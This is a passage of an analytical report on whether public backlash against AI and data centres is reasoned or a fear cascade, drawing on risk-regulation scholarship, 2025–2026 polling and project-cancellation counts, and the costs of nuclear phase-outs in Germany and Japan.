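Scholars of law and psychology have argued for decades about how far governments should follow the public's judgement of risk. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) gives one of the main reasons for caution. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Suppose a few residents say a data centre dried up a well in another county. Neighbours who know nothing about wells reasonably treat this as evidence and repeat it. Each repetition makes the danger easier to call to mind, so the next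 listener finds it more plausible.

Kuran and Sunstein call this an informational cascade. In a reputational cascade, people repeat the claim to win their neighbours' approval, whatever they privately believe. The two usually reinforce each other and together form an availability cascade. Activists, companies and officials can deliberately start one by publicising a vivid case. Because so much depends on which story spreads first, similar countries can react very differently to the same danger, as France and the United States did to nuclear power.

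A cascade can also spread a true belief, or break a silence about a real problem that everyone was afraid to mention. It can make people complacent, too. Axios sums up the AI laboratories' message as "Get on the AI train or get left behind", and that idea could also spread through a cascade. So even when a fear has spread this way, someone still has to check whether it is true.

Secret ballots can partly test whether a cascade explains the hostility to AI. Kuran and Sunstein warn that even if 80% of Americans say they support cleaning up a waste site, most may privately oppose it, because some people hide their doubts. They therefore recommend anonymous polls. Trenton's vote to limit data centres, which 80% of voters supported, was by secret ballot, so fear of what the neighbours would think can't explain much of that result. An informational cascade still could, since people can sincerely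 hold a mistaken view, even in private.

Kuran and Sunstein proposed checks to stop false alarms from shaping the law, including peer review, cost-benefit analysis, a public database of scientific findings about risks, and more protection for civil servants from sudden mass demands. But they didn't want experts to decide everything. Even if regulating bicycles would save more lives than regulating coal-fired power stations, they said, the government need not start with bicycles, because the public may have good reasons to treat the two risks differently.

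### What a count of deaths leaves out

The psychologist Paul Slovic and others have studied those reasons. Kuran and Sunstein, who review this research, report that flying worries people more than driving does because drivers feel in control. People also give extra weight to risks that could be catastrophic, threaten future generations, fall unfairly on some groups, or were imposed on them by somebody else. Most people would see a difference between ten deaths among mountain climbers and ten among the neighbours of a chemical plant, because only the climbers chose the risk. An official who counted only deaths would treat the two cases as the same.

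By these criteria, the public has good reason to object to a data centre that a distant company builds beside people's homes. It has even better reason to worry about an AI catastrophe, which would be irreversible, imposed on everyone, and a threat to future generations. Heeding the public's way of judging risk might therefore strengthen the case for preventing catastrophe.

Some researchers say that experts and the public have "rival rationalities", and that the public's is the broader one. Kuran and Sunstein accept that such judgements should influence the law if they survive scrutiny, but warn that what looks like richer reasoning is often just a cascade. Slovic's own research supports some caution. People who learn only that an unfamiliar technology is risky tend to conclude that its benefits are small too. A resident who has heard about a data centre's noise, but not about the tax it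 would pay, may conclude that it would bring the town nothing.

### Values or blunders?

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein went further and proposed giving authority over risk to experts whom politicians could not easily pressure. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues replied in *Fear of Democracy* (2005) that he had misunderstood what many public fears are. They argued that people form beliefs about risk that reflect and reinforce their view of how society should work, a tendency they call cultural cognition. For example, someone who trusts markets tends to think that industry is safe. Experts do this too, which helps explain why they disagree with one another.

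If a fear expresses a person's idea of a good society, experts who overrule it to correct a mistake also remove that idea from the law. *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* (Kahan and Slovic, 2006) concluded that a genuine commitment to democracy forbids officials from simply dismissing such fears as the product of limited reasoning.

The dispute led to a well-known experiment, which Kahan recalls in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016). He and his colleagues gave people a small table of results from an invented study and asked what the results showed. When the study was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers got the answer right more often. When it was about gun control, being good with numbers helped mainly if the right answer suited the person's politics. Better reasoning and more information may therefore fail to settle a dispute about risk, so a database may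 not calm the public.

But the experiment also weakens the case for treating fears as values, because the table had a correct answer and many participants missed it. In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Weekend update*, Kahan writes that "culture is prior to fact", meaning that people's cultural loyalties affect which evidence they can recognise as valid. Residents may be quicker to believe that a data centre will dry up their wells because they dislike large companies. That dislike deserves a hearing in a democracy, but it isn't evidence about what will happen to the wells.

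Kahan and colleagues concede that the best defence of Sunstein's plan may be that it keeps the law out of bitter fights in which each side uses regulation to promote its own picture of society. The dispute over AI doesn't yet look like such a fight. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, note that opposition to data centres doesn't follow party lines, whereas a dispute driven by cultural loyalties usually would. Slovic's findings about unfair and imposed risks seem to explain this opposition better than cultural loyalties do, at least for now.

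### A town refuses a data centre

Suppose a town of 4,000 households votes to refuse a data centre. The company would have paid $2 million a year in local tax and created 50 jobs, which would raise residents' incomes by $500,000 a year in total. The 300 households nearest the site would have put up with a constant hum, and each would pay $2,000 a year to avoid it, or $600,000 altogether. The company will now build in the next county, so electricity bills will be the same either way. By refusing, the town gives up

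$2,000,000 + $500,000 − $600,000 = $1,900,000 a year

or $475 per household, though the next county gains the tax and the jobs.

On Sunstein's account, the refusal is an overreaction if those figures are correct and the residents acted on a false belief. If they thought the centre would dry up their wells, and an independent hydrologist finds that it would use very little water, they have given up $1.9 million a year for nothing. If the wells would fail, at a cost of $3 million a year, the town was right to refuse.

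Slovic's research suggests asking what residents get for the $475. They may think it wrong to make 300 households suffer so that the other 3,700 can pay less tax. If they know the price and would still pay it, they haven't overreacted, unless they could have dealt with the unfairness for less. The town could have offered each of the 300 households $4,000 a year, twice what the noise costs them, and kept $800,000 of the tax. If those households would gladly have accepted, the town's refusal made everybody there worse off.

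In Kahan's view, the vote may be about whether residents or a technology company should run the town, and no sum of money can show that residents are wrong to care about that. But they can still act on that concern badly. If the company builds just across the town boundary, residents will hear the same hum and have no contract limiting it. A refusal that leaves them with less control than they could have negotiated is an overreaction by their own standards. The vote would also be suspect if one part of the town had used it mainly to punish another, such as the farmers who wanted to sell their land.

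Whether the wells would dry up matters on all these accounts. Paying a hydrologist to find out is therefore not taking the company's side, as long as the hydrologist is free to report that they would.

### People who had no vote

The town could get its facts right, hold a fair vote and still harm people elsewhere. One refusal will hardly affect a patient in another country, because the company will build somewhere else. If thousands of towns refuse, computing power may become scarce enough to slow medical research, although no town voted for that. Holly Buck, who studies the environment at the University at Buffalo, raises a related objection in Jacobin, which Democracy Now! quotes. She thinks a moratorium would send the burdens to places with weaker governments and probably concentrate wealth further. She would rather regulate AI as a public utility. Taylor answers that nobody will get democratic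 control of AI without leverage, which may well be true but doesn't help the people who end up living beside the relocated data centre.

Approving a data centre also affects people who had no say. By one estimate, a project in Utah could raise the state's greenhouse gas emissions by 50%. Companies trying to build superintelligence are taking a risk on behalf of everyone alive and everyone who might live later, so Häggström's demand for worldwide consent applies far more strongly to them than to any town. Anyone who objects that patients had no vote on a moratorium should make the same objection about the technology.

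If most people came to love AI and voted to build it as fast as possible, the chance that it would kill them would not change. Few of those who now call public opposition a democratic verdict would accept the opposite verdict without argument. A fair vote gives officials a strong reason to carry out a decision and gives a funder a reason not to manipulate voters, but it doesn't measure how many people the decision will help or harm.

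So counting a backlash as a harm begs the question when someone adds up all the refused data centres and unused tools and calls the total a loss, but not when they count only the net harm and give some weight to fairness and consent. A funder can accept a town's right to refuse a data centre and still record that a patient elsewhere got a drug later as a result.

### Good reasons for a bad rule

People can also be right to distrust AI companies but demand a rule that does little to address the reason for their distrust. Schneier and Sanders applaud the communities that are debating data centres, but worry that the buildings distract from the concentration of wealth and political power in a few companies. A ban on new data centres doesn't reduce that power and might add to it, because companies that already have data centres would face fewer new rivals.

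Taylor and Jacobin can answer that the ban is a bargaining tool, so it doesn't have to solve the problem directly. There is some evidence that pressure works. The technology newsletter Platformer reports that companies are offering to cover electricity rate increases, pay for infrastructure and retrain workers, and that the big laboratories are funding a $500 million effort to test ideas such as insurance against lost wages. The companies may have had other reasons for some of these measures. They are also offering money, while Taylor wants a share in the decisions.

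A ban on data centres gives a town leverage over a company only if the town is willing to lift it. If the town promises to do so once the company accepts an independent noise monitor and a binding limit, the company has a reason to agree. A permanent ban offers no such reason, so the town can defend it only on its direct effects.

### Causes and expression

The lesson for funders is to distinguish the causes of distrust from its expression. Suppose 60% of a town opposes a data centre. One funder pays for an advertising campaign that cuts opposition to 45%, and the company builds, but the 300 nearest households still have to live with the noise and get no compensation. In a similar town, another funder pays for an independent study and a lawyer to help residents negotiate. Opposition falls only to 55%, and the town rejects the data centre because the company won't accept a limit on noise.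 Judged by opinion polls, the advertisements would look like the better investment, even though they helped impose a harm that residents had correctly foreseen.

Work on the causes of opposition is probably also more neglected than efforts to win the public over. Companies that sell AI already pay for those efforts, but they have much less reason to pay for inspectors who might embarrass them or to help residents negotiate better terms, so a philanthropist's money is more likely to make a difference there. Some of this work would also reduce the danger of catastrophe. An outside body that can inspect a company's most powerful systems and publish its findings gives the public better grounds for trust and a better chance of hearing about a dangerous system in time.

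If people's distrust rests on a false belief, giving them information can address its cause. This is the best argument for a hospital showing patients how well its diagnostic tool performs. But the hospital has to publish the tool's failures too. If the tool often misses tumours in younger women, more of them will rightly refuse it once they find out.

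## How strong opposition to AI is, and what it has stopped

By late 2026 most Americans said they were more worried than excited about AI, and an even larger majority opposed building a data centre near their homes. Local campaigns had stopped dozens of projects. Yet about half of American adults were using AI chatbots, and developers had a record amount of data-centre capacity under construction. The backlash looks stronger or weaker depending on whether one measures opinions, behaviour or the projects stopped.

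### Worry rose early, then levelled off

Pew Research Center (2026) regularly asks Americans how they feel about AI's growing role in everyday life. They can answer that their concern outweighs their excitement, that their excitement outweighs their concern, or that they feel both equally. The latest survey, of 3,488 adults in June 2026, has a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. The yearly results in the table come from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

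| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | More concerned, under 30 | More concerned, 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% | 43% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% | 45% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% | 61% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% | 59% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% | 56% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% | 59% |

Almost the entire rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as ChatGPT was becoming popular. Bostrom raised his fear of a permanent ban in late 2023, partly because attitudes had shifted so much in a year. Responses to Pew's question then stopped shifting. The question isn't about extinction or bans, so the result doesn't directly test his fear, but it is a good reason not to extrapolate from one year of large change.

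Young adults are the exception. The share who are mostly concerned rose by 16 points between 2024 and 2026, and the share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% to 73%.

How hostile the public looks also depends on the question. *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data* (Alberto, 2026) collects many of the available polls. In March 2026, NBC News found that 57% of 1,000 registered voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and 34% thought the opposite. Two months later, Politico and the polling firm Public First put the figures at 43% and 33% among 2,035 adults. Opinion probably didn't soften that much in two months. In the second poll, 24% were on neither side, compared with 9% in the first, which suggests that many people have no firm view and lean towards the risks when pressed. In the Politico poll, 44% also said that AI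 was developing too quickly, including 42% of 2024 Trump voters and 49% of Harris voters.

Many Americans also dislike the industry's leaders. Pew found in February 2025 that 67% of Americans had an unfavourable view of Mark Zuckerberg and 54% of Elon Musk. Opinion of Musk splits sharply by party and is probably as much about politics as about AI. Polls for the Tech Oversight Project put OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's net favourability at −16 in June 2025 and −36 in a later round. The group is a critic of large technology companies, so its numbers deserve some caution.

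Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, report that Americans are more concerned about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries Pew has surveyed. To prevent advanced AI permanently, a ban would have to hold in those countries too.

### The turn against data centres

Opinion on data centres has changed much faster than opinion on AI. In March 2026 the polling company Gallup asked Americans whether they would favour or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area" to support AI (Jones 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). Of respondents, 48% were strongly opposed and 23% somewhat opposed, while only 7% were strongly in favour. In the same survey 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant, and opposition to nuclear plants has never exceeded 63% since Gallup began asking about them in 2001.

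*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports lower overall opposition than Gallup but a steep rise. Opposition to new local data centres went from 49% in February and March to 61% in a survey of 1,320 citizens that ended in mid-July. The gap with Gallup is at least partly because people could say they neither supported nor opposed the centres, and a quarter did. Strong opposition, at 44%, was close to Gallup's figure.

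Polls with other wordings also show opposition rising. Change Research found that opposition among registered voters rose from 26% in March 2025 to 65% in April 2026. Heatmap, an energy news and data company, found voters almost evenly split in September 2025. *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that Heatmap's polling put opposition to a nearby data centre at 75% by August 2026.

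The issue may also be becoming more partisan. In October 2025, Marquette Law School found that 53% of Wisconsin's Republican voters and 56% of its Democrats thought the costs of large data centres outweighed the benefits. Over the next four months, the share rose to 55% among Republicans and 85% among Democrats. Schneier and Sanders were right that opposition crossed party lines, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center still found majorities in both parties against local data centres. But if Wisconsin is typical, the dispute could come to resemble the gun control fights Kahan studied, in which people's loyalties affect which evidence they accept.

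Some of the opposition rests on doubtful beliefs. In Loudoun County, Virginia, data centres pay for schools and hold down property taxes. But a poll by the *Washington Post* and George Mason University's Schar School found that 51% of voters there thought the centres were making their tax bills worse.

### AI, or the building next door?

The commentator Matthew Yglesias (2026), in *I'm not convinced the "A.I. backlash" is real*, doubts that the fight over data centres is a backlash against AI and argues that opponents are worried about local effects. If he is right, lower electricity bills and quieter cooling fans would end much of the opposition, and a poll finding 75% opposition to a local data centre would not show that as many people support restraining AI.

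The reasons people give mostly support him. When Gallup asked opponents in April to give their reasons in their own words, half mentioned the resources that data centres use, mainly water and energy. About a fifth mentioned the quality of local life, and about as many mentioned costs such as higher utility bills. Most of the remaining answers were worries about AI itself.

Polling by the Annenberg Public Policy Center provides a better test of whether dislike of AI drives opposition to data centres, because it doesn't depend on people knowing their own motives. Among people who hadn't used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to harm the country over the next decade, compared with 29% of the heaviest users. If dislike of AI were driving the opposition, heavy users should have been much less opposed to data centres, but 60% of them were opposed, compared with 64% of non-users. Local opposition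 also rose by 12 points in a few months, while expectations of AI's effect on the country didn't change.

Other evidence suggests that opposition to data centres is partly opposition to AI. It is highest among people under 30, at 70%, and worry about AI has also grown most in that age group. Exit polls reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) indicate that voters' views of data centres tracked their views of AI. People may also choose the objections that work, since a council can refuse a building because of its noise or water use but can seldom refuse one because residents dislike what the computers inside will do.

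Yglesias seems mostly right about why opposition to data centres grew so quickly in 2026. The title of his essay goes too far, though, because about half of Americans have been more worried than excited about AI in every yearly Pew survey since 2023, and 68% told Annenberg's researchers that the government had done too little to regulate AI. There seem to be two overlapping kinds of hostility. A broad unease about AI has been fairly steady and has had little visible effect so far, while a narrower objection to data centres has spread fast and stopped a good deal.

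A bill in Congress may help show how separate opposition to data centres is from dislike of AI. It would make regulators charge large data centres for the grid upgrades they need, instead of spreading the cost across everyone's bills. A House committee approved it 52 to 0 in July. On Yglesias's view, if such a law passed and household bills stopped rising, opposition to data centres should fall even if people liked AI no better.

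### People distrust AI and use it anyway

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February. About half said they used AI chatbots, up substantially since the summer of 2024, and roughly a quarter used one every day. Gallup surveyed people aged 14 to 29 for the Walton Family Foundation and a venture capital firm. Their use of AI held steady over a year, while the share who felt excited about it fell by 14 points to 22% and the share who felt angry rose by 9 points to 31%. Excitement fell by 18 points even among daily users.

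These figures show that hostility to AI can rise without use falling, so opinion polls alone aren't enough to estimate the benefits lost to a backlash. People who use AI may still sincerely distrust it. A student may use a chatbot because her classmates do, and an office worker because his manager expects it.

The most serious losses would be in medicine, but there is little evidence of them. Brookings's claim that distrust slows adoption is plausible in general, but it doesn't establish that patients have gone without a useful diagnosis because they or their hospitals distrusted AI. The polls are mildly reassuring. Of the 13 areas Annenberg's researchers asked about, medical research was the only one in which more people expected AI to do good than harm, by 57% to 16%. However, supporting AI in research is different from letting it read one's own scan. It is reasonable to worry that distrust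 keeps patients from useful diagnoses, but nobody knows how large the loss is. To measure it, someone would have to find hospitals that had the same tool at the same price, compare how often patients or doctors refused it, and check whether the refusals led to worse results.

### Counting the projects that opponents stopped

The losses are easier to see in construction, though still hard to count. The first broad tally was *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* (2025) by Data Center Watch, a research group that follows local opposition. It covered about two years up to March 2025. The group counts a project as blocked if the authorities refuse it a permit or the developer withdraws it in response to local opposition, and as delayed if its timetable has slipped but the developer is still seeking approval. By these definitions, opponents had blocked $18 billion of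 projects and delayed $46 billion.

A single proposal in Arizona accounted for $14 billion of the $18 billion counted as blocked. Its developer, Tract, withdrew it in May 2024 and announced a similar project in the same area that August, with the local mayor's support. Data Center Watch treats a similar proposal on a nearby site as a new project, so it still counts the first one as blocked. Most of the $18 billion in investment may therefore have moved to a nearby site.

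Developers may also abandon delayed projects. The largest project on the delayed list was a $24.7 billion complex near the Manassas battlefield in Virginia, which residents were fighting in court. In July 2026, one of its two developers, QTS, abandoned the plan after further protests and legal challenges, according to S&P Global (2026).

Later counts are much larger, but they don't all measure the same thing. Fortune (2026) reports the political risk analyst Miquel Vila's total for 2025, and Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports a stricter one from Heatmap, which counted only cancellations. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) covers the first quarter of 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) covers the second. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports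 a count by the firm Relae for July to September.

| Period | Who counted | What they counted | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Vila | Blocked or delayed | 48 | $156 billion |
| 2025 | Heatmap | Cancelled | 25 | Not given |
| January to March 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
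| July to September 2026 | Relae | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |
| July to September 2026 | Heatmap | Cancelled | Not given | $130 billion |

For the same three months, Heatmap's figure is twice Relae's. Heatmap thinks even its own total of $260 billion for the year to September is too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose their cost. The trackers differ on whether the movement is still accelerating. Heatmap says half of the year's cancelled investment came in the third quarter. But Data Center Watch's figure for disrupted investment nearly halved between the first quarter and the second. Its count of opposition groups jumped from 396 to 833 in the three months to March, then rose only to 843. All the trackers show opponents stopping far more than in 2024, when Heatmap found just six cancellations.

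Campaigns can succeed quickly. In February 2026 the city council of New Brunswick, New Jersey, voted unanimously to block a small data centre less than two weeks after the public learned of it. Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026) reports that more than 300 people had come to a room built for 80. Other campaigns fail completely. Fortune reports that residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, but construction began a few weeks later.

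### Was it the opposition?

A project that stalls after meeting opposition may have stalled for another reason. Data Center Watch warns that blaming opposition alone oversimplifies, since developers also depend on utilities, tax incentives and the market. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that early in 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate expected delays to 30 to 50% of the 140 data centres due to open that year. Sightline blamed shortages of power and grid equipment as well as local opposition. Its database then listed only nine outright cancellations, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), although more than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 had opened late or were still unfinished.

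It is hard to tell how much opposition delays a data centre, because the site may also be waiting for power. Suppose a data centre takes two years to build, the local utility needs four years to connect it to the grid, and opponents hold up its permit for 18 months. The developer can still finish in three and a half years, six months before the power arrives, so the dispute does not delay the opening. A tracker would still list the project as delayed by opposition. If the utility could connect the site in two years, the same dispute would delay the opening by the full 18 months.

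Relae's count gives the clearest evidence that opposition matters, because McLaren reports how each project ended. Local governments formally denied seven of the 16 and stopped four more by changing their zoning. Developers withdrew the other five, perhaps because of the protests but perhaps also because funding or power had fallen through. Public bodies therefore made the decision in about two-thirds of the cases, though some of those projects might have failed later anyway.

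### Bans and pauses

More than 300 cities, towns and counties now have bans or moratoriums on data centres. Some acted before any developer had shown interest. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes Harpersville, Alabama, which adopted a six-month moratorium because developers had approached its neighbours, and Independence County, Arkansas, which cited its limited water supply and halted data centres through the end of 2031, though it had received no proposal. These early restrictions may reflect fear spreading from town to town, which would fit Kuran and Sunstein's description of a cascade. They could equally be prudent, since a town that waits for an application may have less time to write good rules.

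On 14 July 2026, New York became the first state to halt large data centres, when Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a pause of up to a year on state permits for any that would draw 50 megawatts or more. Most other state legislatures have not passed similar measures. S&P Global notes that by July lawmakers in 14 other states had considered bills to ban or delay construction, but six of the bills had failed and a governor had vetoed another.

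Governor Greg Abbott had promised that Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he paused new grid connections for data centres, ordered an audit and said that the state would stop issuing permits. An announced pause can be much weaker than it sounds. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that the advocacy group Public Citizen found Texas still issuing some permits after the announcement, and the state then shut down the automatic system responsible.

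### Protests and votes

Over one weekend in July 2026, opponents of data centres held 142 protests in 42 states. Much of the opposition has gone through council meetings, petitions and elections, but some has turned violent. According to Yglesias, Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, warned that people would soon be bombing data centres and imprisoning technology executives unless the industry changed public opinion of it.

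On 3 November, voters sided with limiting data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), though other counts of the measures differ slightly. Only five of the measures were full bans. Twelve were partial bans, many of them only for the largest centres, and three were six-month moratoriums. Nine of the 40 were advisory votes with no legal force. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (National Law Review, 2026) adds that state law often protects projects that already have approval.

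The same day's elections for office are harder to interpret. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from the Republicans. In NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) reports that pro-industry super PACs struggled to turn their money into victories.

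But Democrats did very well overall in this election. Two days after the vote, Bonatesta put their net gain at 262 state legislative seats, with advances in 33 states. Voters also ranked the economy and corruption above data centres. Abbott had changed sides on the issue but still lost to an opponent who called his pause one "in name only" and promised a real moratorium. In September, Data Center Watch had found limited evidence that a candidate's position on data centres consistently decides elections. The ballot measures are better evidence of what people want because they were only about data centres.

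### What has not slowed

None of this had reduced total construction by the middle of 2026. Data Center Frontier's *CBRE* (2026), which summarises figures from the property company CBRE, reports that developers in the main North American markets had a record 7,481 megawatts under construction in the first half of the year, a quarter more than a year earlier. Only 1.4% of existing capacity was vacant, a record low. Spending plans are rising too. In September Tom's Hardware put the largest cloud companies' expected capital spending for 2026 at $745 billion, and by October Heatmap was reporting more than $800 billion for the largest technology companies.

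The $260 billion of cancelled projects is their announced cost, which covers many years of building, whereas that $800 billion is one year's spending. A developer who loses one site may also spend the same money at another. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about a third, but this doesn't measure how much of the boom opponents have stopped.

Construction figures aren't conclusive either, because most of the data centres being built in early 2026 got their permits before opposition became so strong. If refusals reduce total construction, the effect should appear a few years later. It could be considerable, since Heatmap estimates that about $1 trillion of planned investment faces sustained opposition and that about half of the projects that met a local backlash in 2026 were cancelled.

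There is even less evidence that the backlash has slowed the training of the most advanced AI systems. The trackers count buildings, and most local rules apply to a building's size or electricity use, whatever its computers do. A laboratory that loses a future site can keep training in its existing data centres or rent space in someone else's, though it may have to pay more for that space. The *National Law Review* reports early signs that centres with permits and power are becoming more valuable as new ones become harder to build, which would benefit the companies that own them.

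If computing power becomes scarce, the backlash might delay medical research well before it delays the most dangerous work, the largest training runs. Tenants had already leased 80% of the capacity under construction in the main markets by mid-2026, and a wealthy laboratory could probably outbid a hospital or a university for the rest.

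## What earlier backlashes against technology cost, and whether they lasted

The campaigns against data centres are too recent for anyone to know how much harm they will do. The backlash against nuclear power and the long fight over genetically modified crops can help test the claims that a backlash against AI can do serious harm and that the harm can become permanent. For nuclear power, economists have estimated how many people died because reactors closed.

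### Germany burns coal instead

Before 2011, Germany got about a quarter of its electricity from nuclear power. One government had agreed to close every reactor by 2022, but a later one, under Angela Merkel, had extended the deadline into the 2030s. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at three reactors in Fukushima, Japan, and about 250,000 Germans joined protests in the following days and weeks. Merkel's government suspended the extension and took eight older reactors offline, which never reopened. By May it had returned to the 2022 deadline.

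Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated how much electricity German power stations would have produced if the closed reactors had kept running. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data from 2010 to 2017, including demand, weather and fuel prices, and used it to predict each station's hourly output with the reactors closed and with them still running. The difference between the two predictions is the estimated effect of the closures.

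On average, nuclear output was 53 terawatt-hours a year lower than it would otherwise have been, a drop of 38%. Hard coal replaced more than half of the lost output, and imports, gas and brown coal replaced most of the rest. Wind and solar power grew quickly in those years, but in their main estimate the three economists assumed that both would have grown anyway and would have replaced coal if the reactors had stayed open. To estimate the deaths caused by the extra coal, they calculated how much more sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxide and soot each station emitted, then applied existing estimates of how such emissions from large European coal plants harm health. They arrived at more than 1,100 extra deaths a year.

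Valued at $7.9 million each, those deaths cost $8.7 billion a year. Climate damage added $1.8 billion, higher running costs $1.6 billion and illness $0.2 billion, but Germany saved about $0.2 billion a year in nuclear waste and accident risk. The net cost was roughly $12 billion a year.

The death toll is uncertain. As a check, Jarvis and colleagues made a second estimate of deaths using readings from pollution monitors near the power stations, which gave a cost of $4.3 billion. They describe the two results as consistent, but the second is half the first and implies only about 540 deaths a year. It may be too low, since it counts only people living within 20 kilometres of a station and covers fewer pollutants. The peer-reviewed version, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, 2022), puts the total cost at €3 to €8 billion a year, well below the original $12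 billion. Deschenes (2022), a co-author, says in a summary, *Out of phase*, that this version uses data up to 2019 and allows for the possibility that the closures sped up investment in renewable power.

The main weakness is that the whole estimate depends on a model's prediction of what would have happened if Germany had kept its reactors, and no extra data can remove that problem. Some of the harm was also due to the older campaign against nuclear power rather than the panic of 2011, because without Merkel's extension the reactors would have closed by 2022 anyway.

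### A small risk of disaster, and a larger everyday one

Germany accepted a steady, nearly invisible harm to avoid an unlikely disaster, and the trade went badly. The reasons matter here because people who put AI catastrophe first recommend a similar trade.

Jarvis and colleagues calculated how likely a disaster would have to be to justify the closures. At $12 billion a year for 21 years, the phase-out would cost about $250 billion. The highest estimates put the cost of the Fukushima accident at about $750 billion. The closures would therefore break even only if, without them, Germany had a one in three chance of an accident that size during those 21 years. One study they cite estimates a 50% chance of such an accident every 60 to 150 years across all the world's reactors, of which Germany had less than 4%. That implies a chance of 1% or less in Germany over the 21 years. With the lowest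 published estimate of the phase-out's cost, €3 billion a year, the break-even chance falls to somewhat under 10%, which is still far above 1%.

Slovic found that people give extra weight to disasters that others impose on them, and a defender of the phase-out can argue that this is reasonable. In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported the policy. But few of them could have weighed the deaths from the air pollution it caused, because a doctor can't trace a heart attack to a particular power station.

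The case doesn't show that it is wrong to accept a certain loss to avoid an unlikely catastrophe. Germany gave up too much because the chance of an accident was small and the country could have recovered from one, even though the damage would have been enormous. The surveyed AI researchers' median estimate of 5% is higher than the chance of a Fukushima-scale accident in Germany, and extinction would be permanent. However, the nuclear estimate draws on decades of operating experience, which the AI estimate lacks.

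### Japan turns down the heating

The nuclear shutdown in Japan harmed people by raising their electricity bills. By May 2012 none of the country's reactors was producing power, and the companies that had relied on them were burning imported gas, oil and coal. Regulators let these companies raise household prices at different times and by different amounts. By the end of 2014 prices had risen 38% in the Tokyo region, where nuclear power had supplied 28% of electricity, but only 15% in Chugoku, where it had supplied 3%.

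Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production*, used those differences to look for deaths in Japan's 21 largest cities. They found that a 10% rise in price cut household electricity use by about 3% after roughly two months. They also found that each day below freezing raised the death rate by about 0.7% compared with a mild day, and that cold weather killed more people when electricity cost more. Most Japanese homes are heated by electric air conditioners, and people seem to have used them less. The extra deaths were mainly from heart and circulatory disease and totalled about 320 a year, or 1,280 from 2011 to 2014.

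The paper's best-known conclusion is that higher prices killed more people than the accident did. The accident's toll was 1,362, combining 1,232 deaths from the evacuation with 130 projected eventual deaths from radiation. The study estimated slightly fewer deaths from higher prices in the big cities, 1,280. Its conclusion therefore depends on assuming that people in the rest of Japan, where 72% of the population lives, responded to prices and cold exactly as people in the big cities did. On that assumption, higher prices killed over 4,500 people.

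The comparison is also the wrong one for judging the shutdown, because its benefit was the chance of preventing another accident, which the study doesn't estimate. The size of the effect is a little surprising too. Neidell and colleagues attribute 19% of the cities' cold-related deaths to an average price rise of 5.8%, which by their own estimate would have reduced electricity use by less than 2%. Poor and elderly people may have cut back much more than the average household, but the data can't confirm it.

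A second group of deaths came from the government's appeals to save power. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) compared regions with different electricity-saving targets and found that the campaigns raised mortality, particularly on very hot days, because people used less air conditioning. Context, a news site, gives the paper's estimate as 7,710 early deaths a year, most of them among the elderly. That is far more than Neidell's group attributed to higher prices, and they found no clear effect of prices on deaths in hot weather. Both results can be right, since an official appeal to switch off the air conditioning might change behaviour on a hot day more than a higher bill does. But if the larger figure is correct, much of the harm came from how the government handled the shortage, since it could have told old people to keep cool.

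### What governments have undone since

Germany closed its last nuclear reactors in 2023, during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. It had already brought coal-fired power stations back into service. Official opinion has since turned against the closures. Katherina Reiche, the economy minister, calls the nuclear exit a grave mistake driven mainly by public fears, according to Swissinfo's *"Abbandono nucleare è stato grave errore", dice ministra energia*. Patrick Graichen, who helped carry out the final closures as a senior official, concedes that the reactors could have kept producing power fairly cheaply, according to Világgazdaság's *Ennyi volt, végül csak elismerték* (2026).

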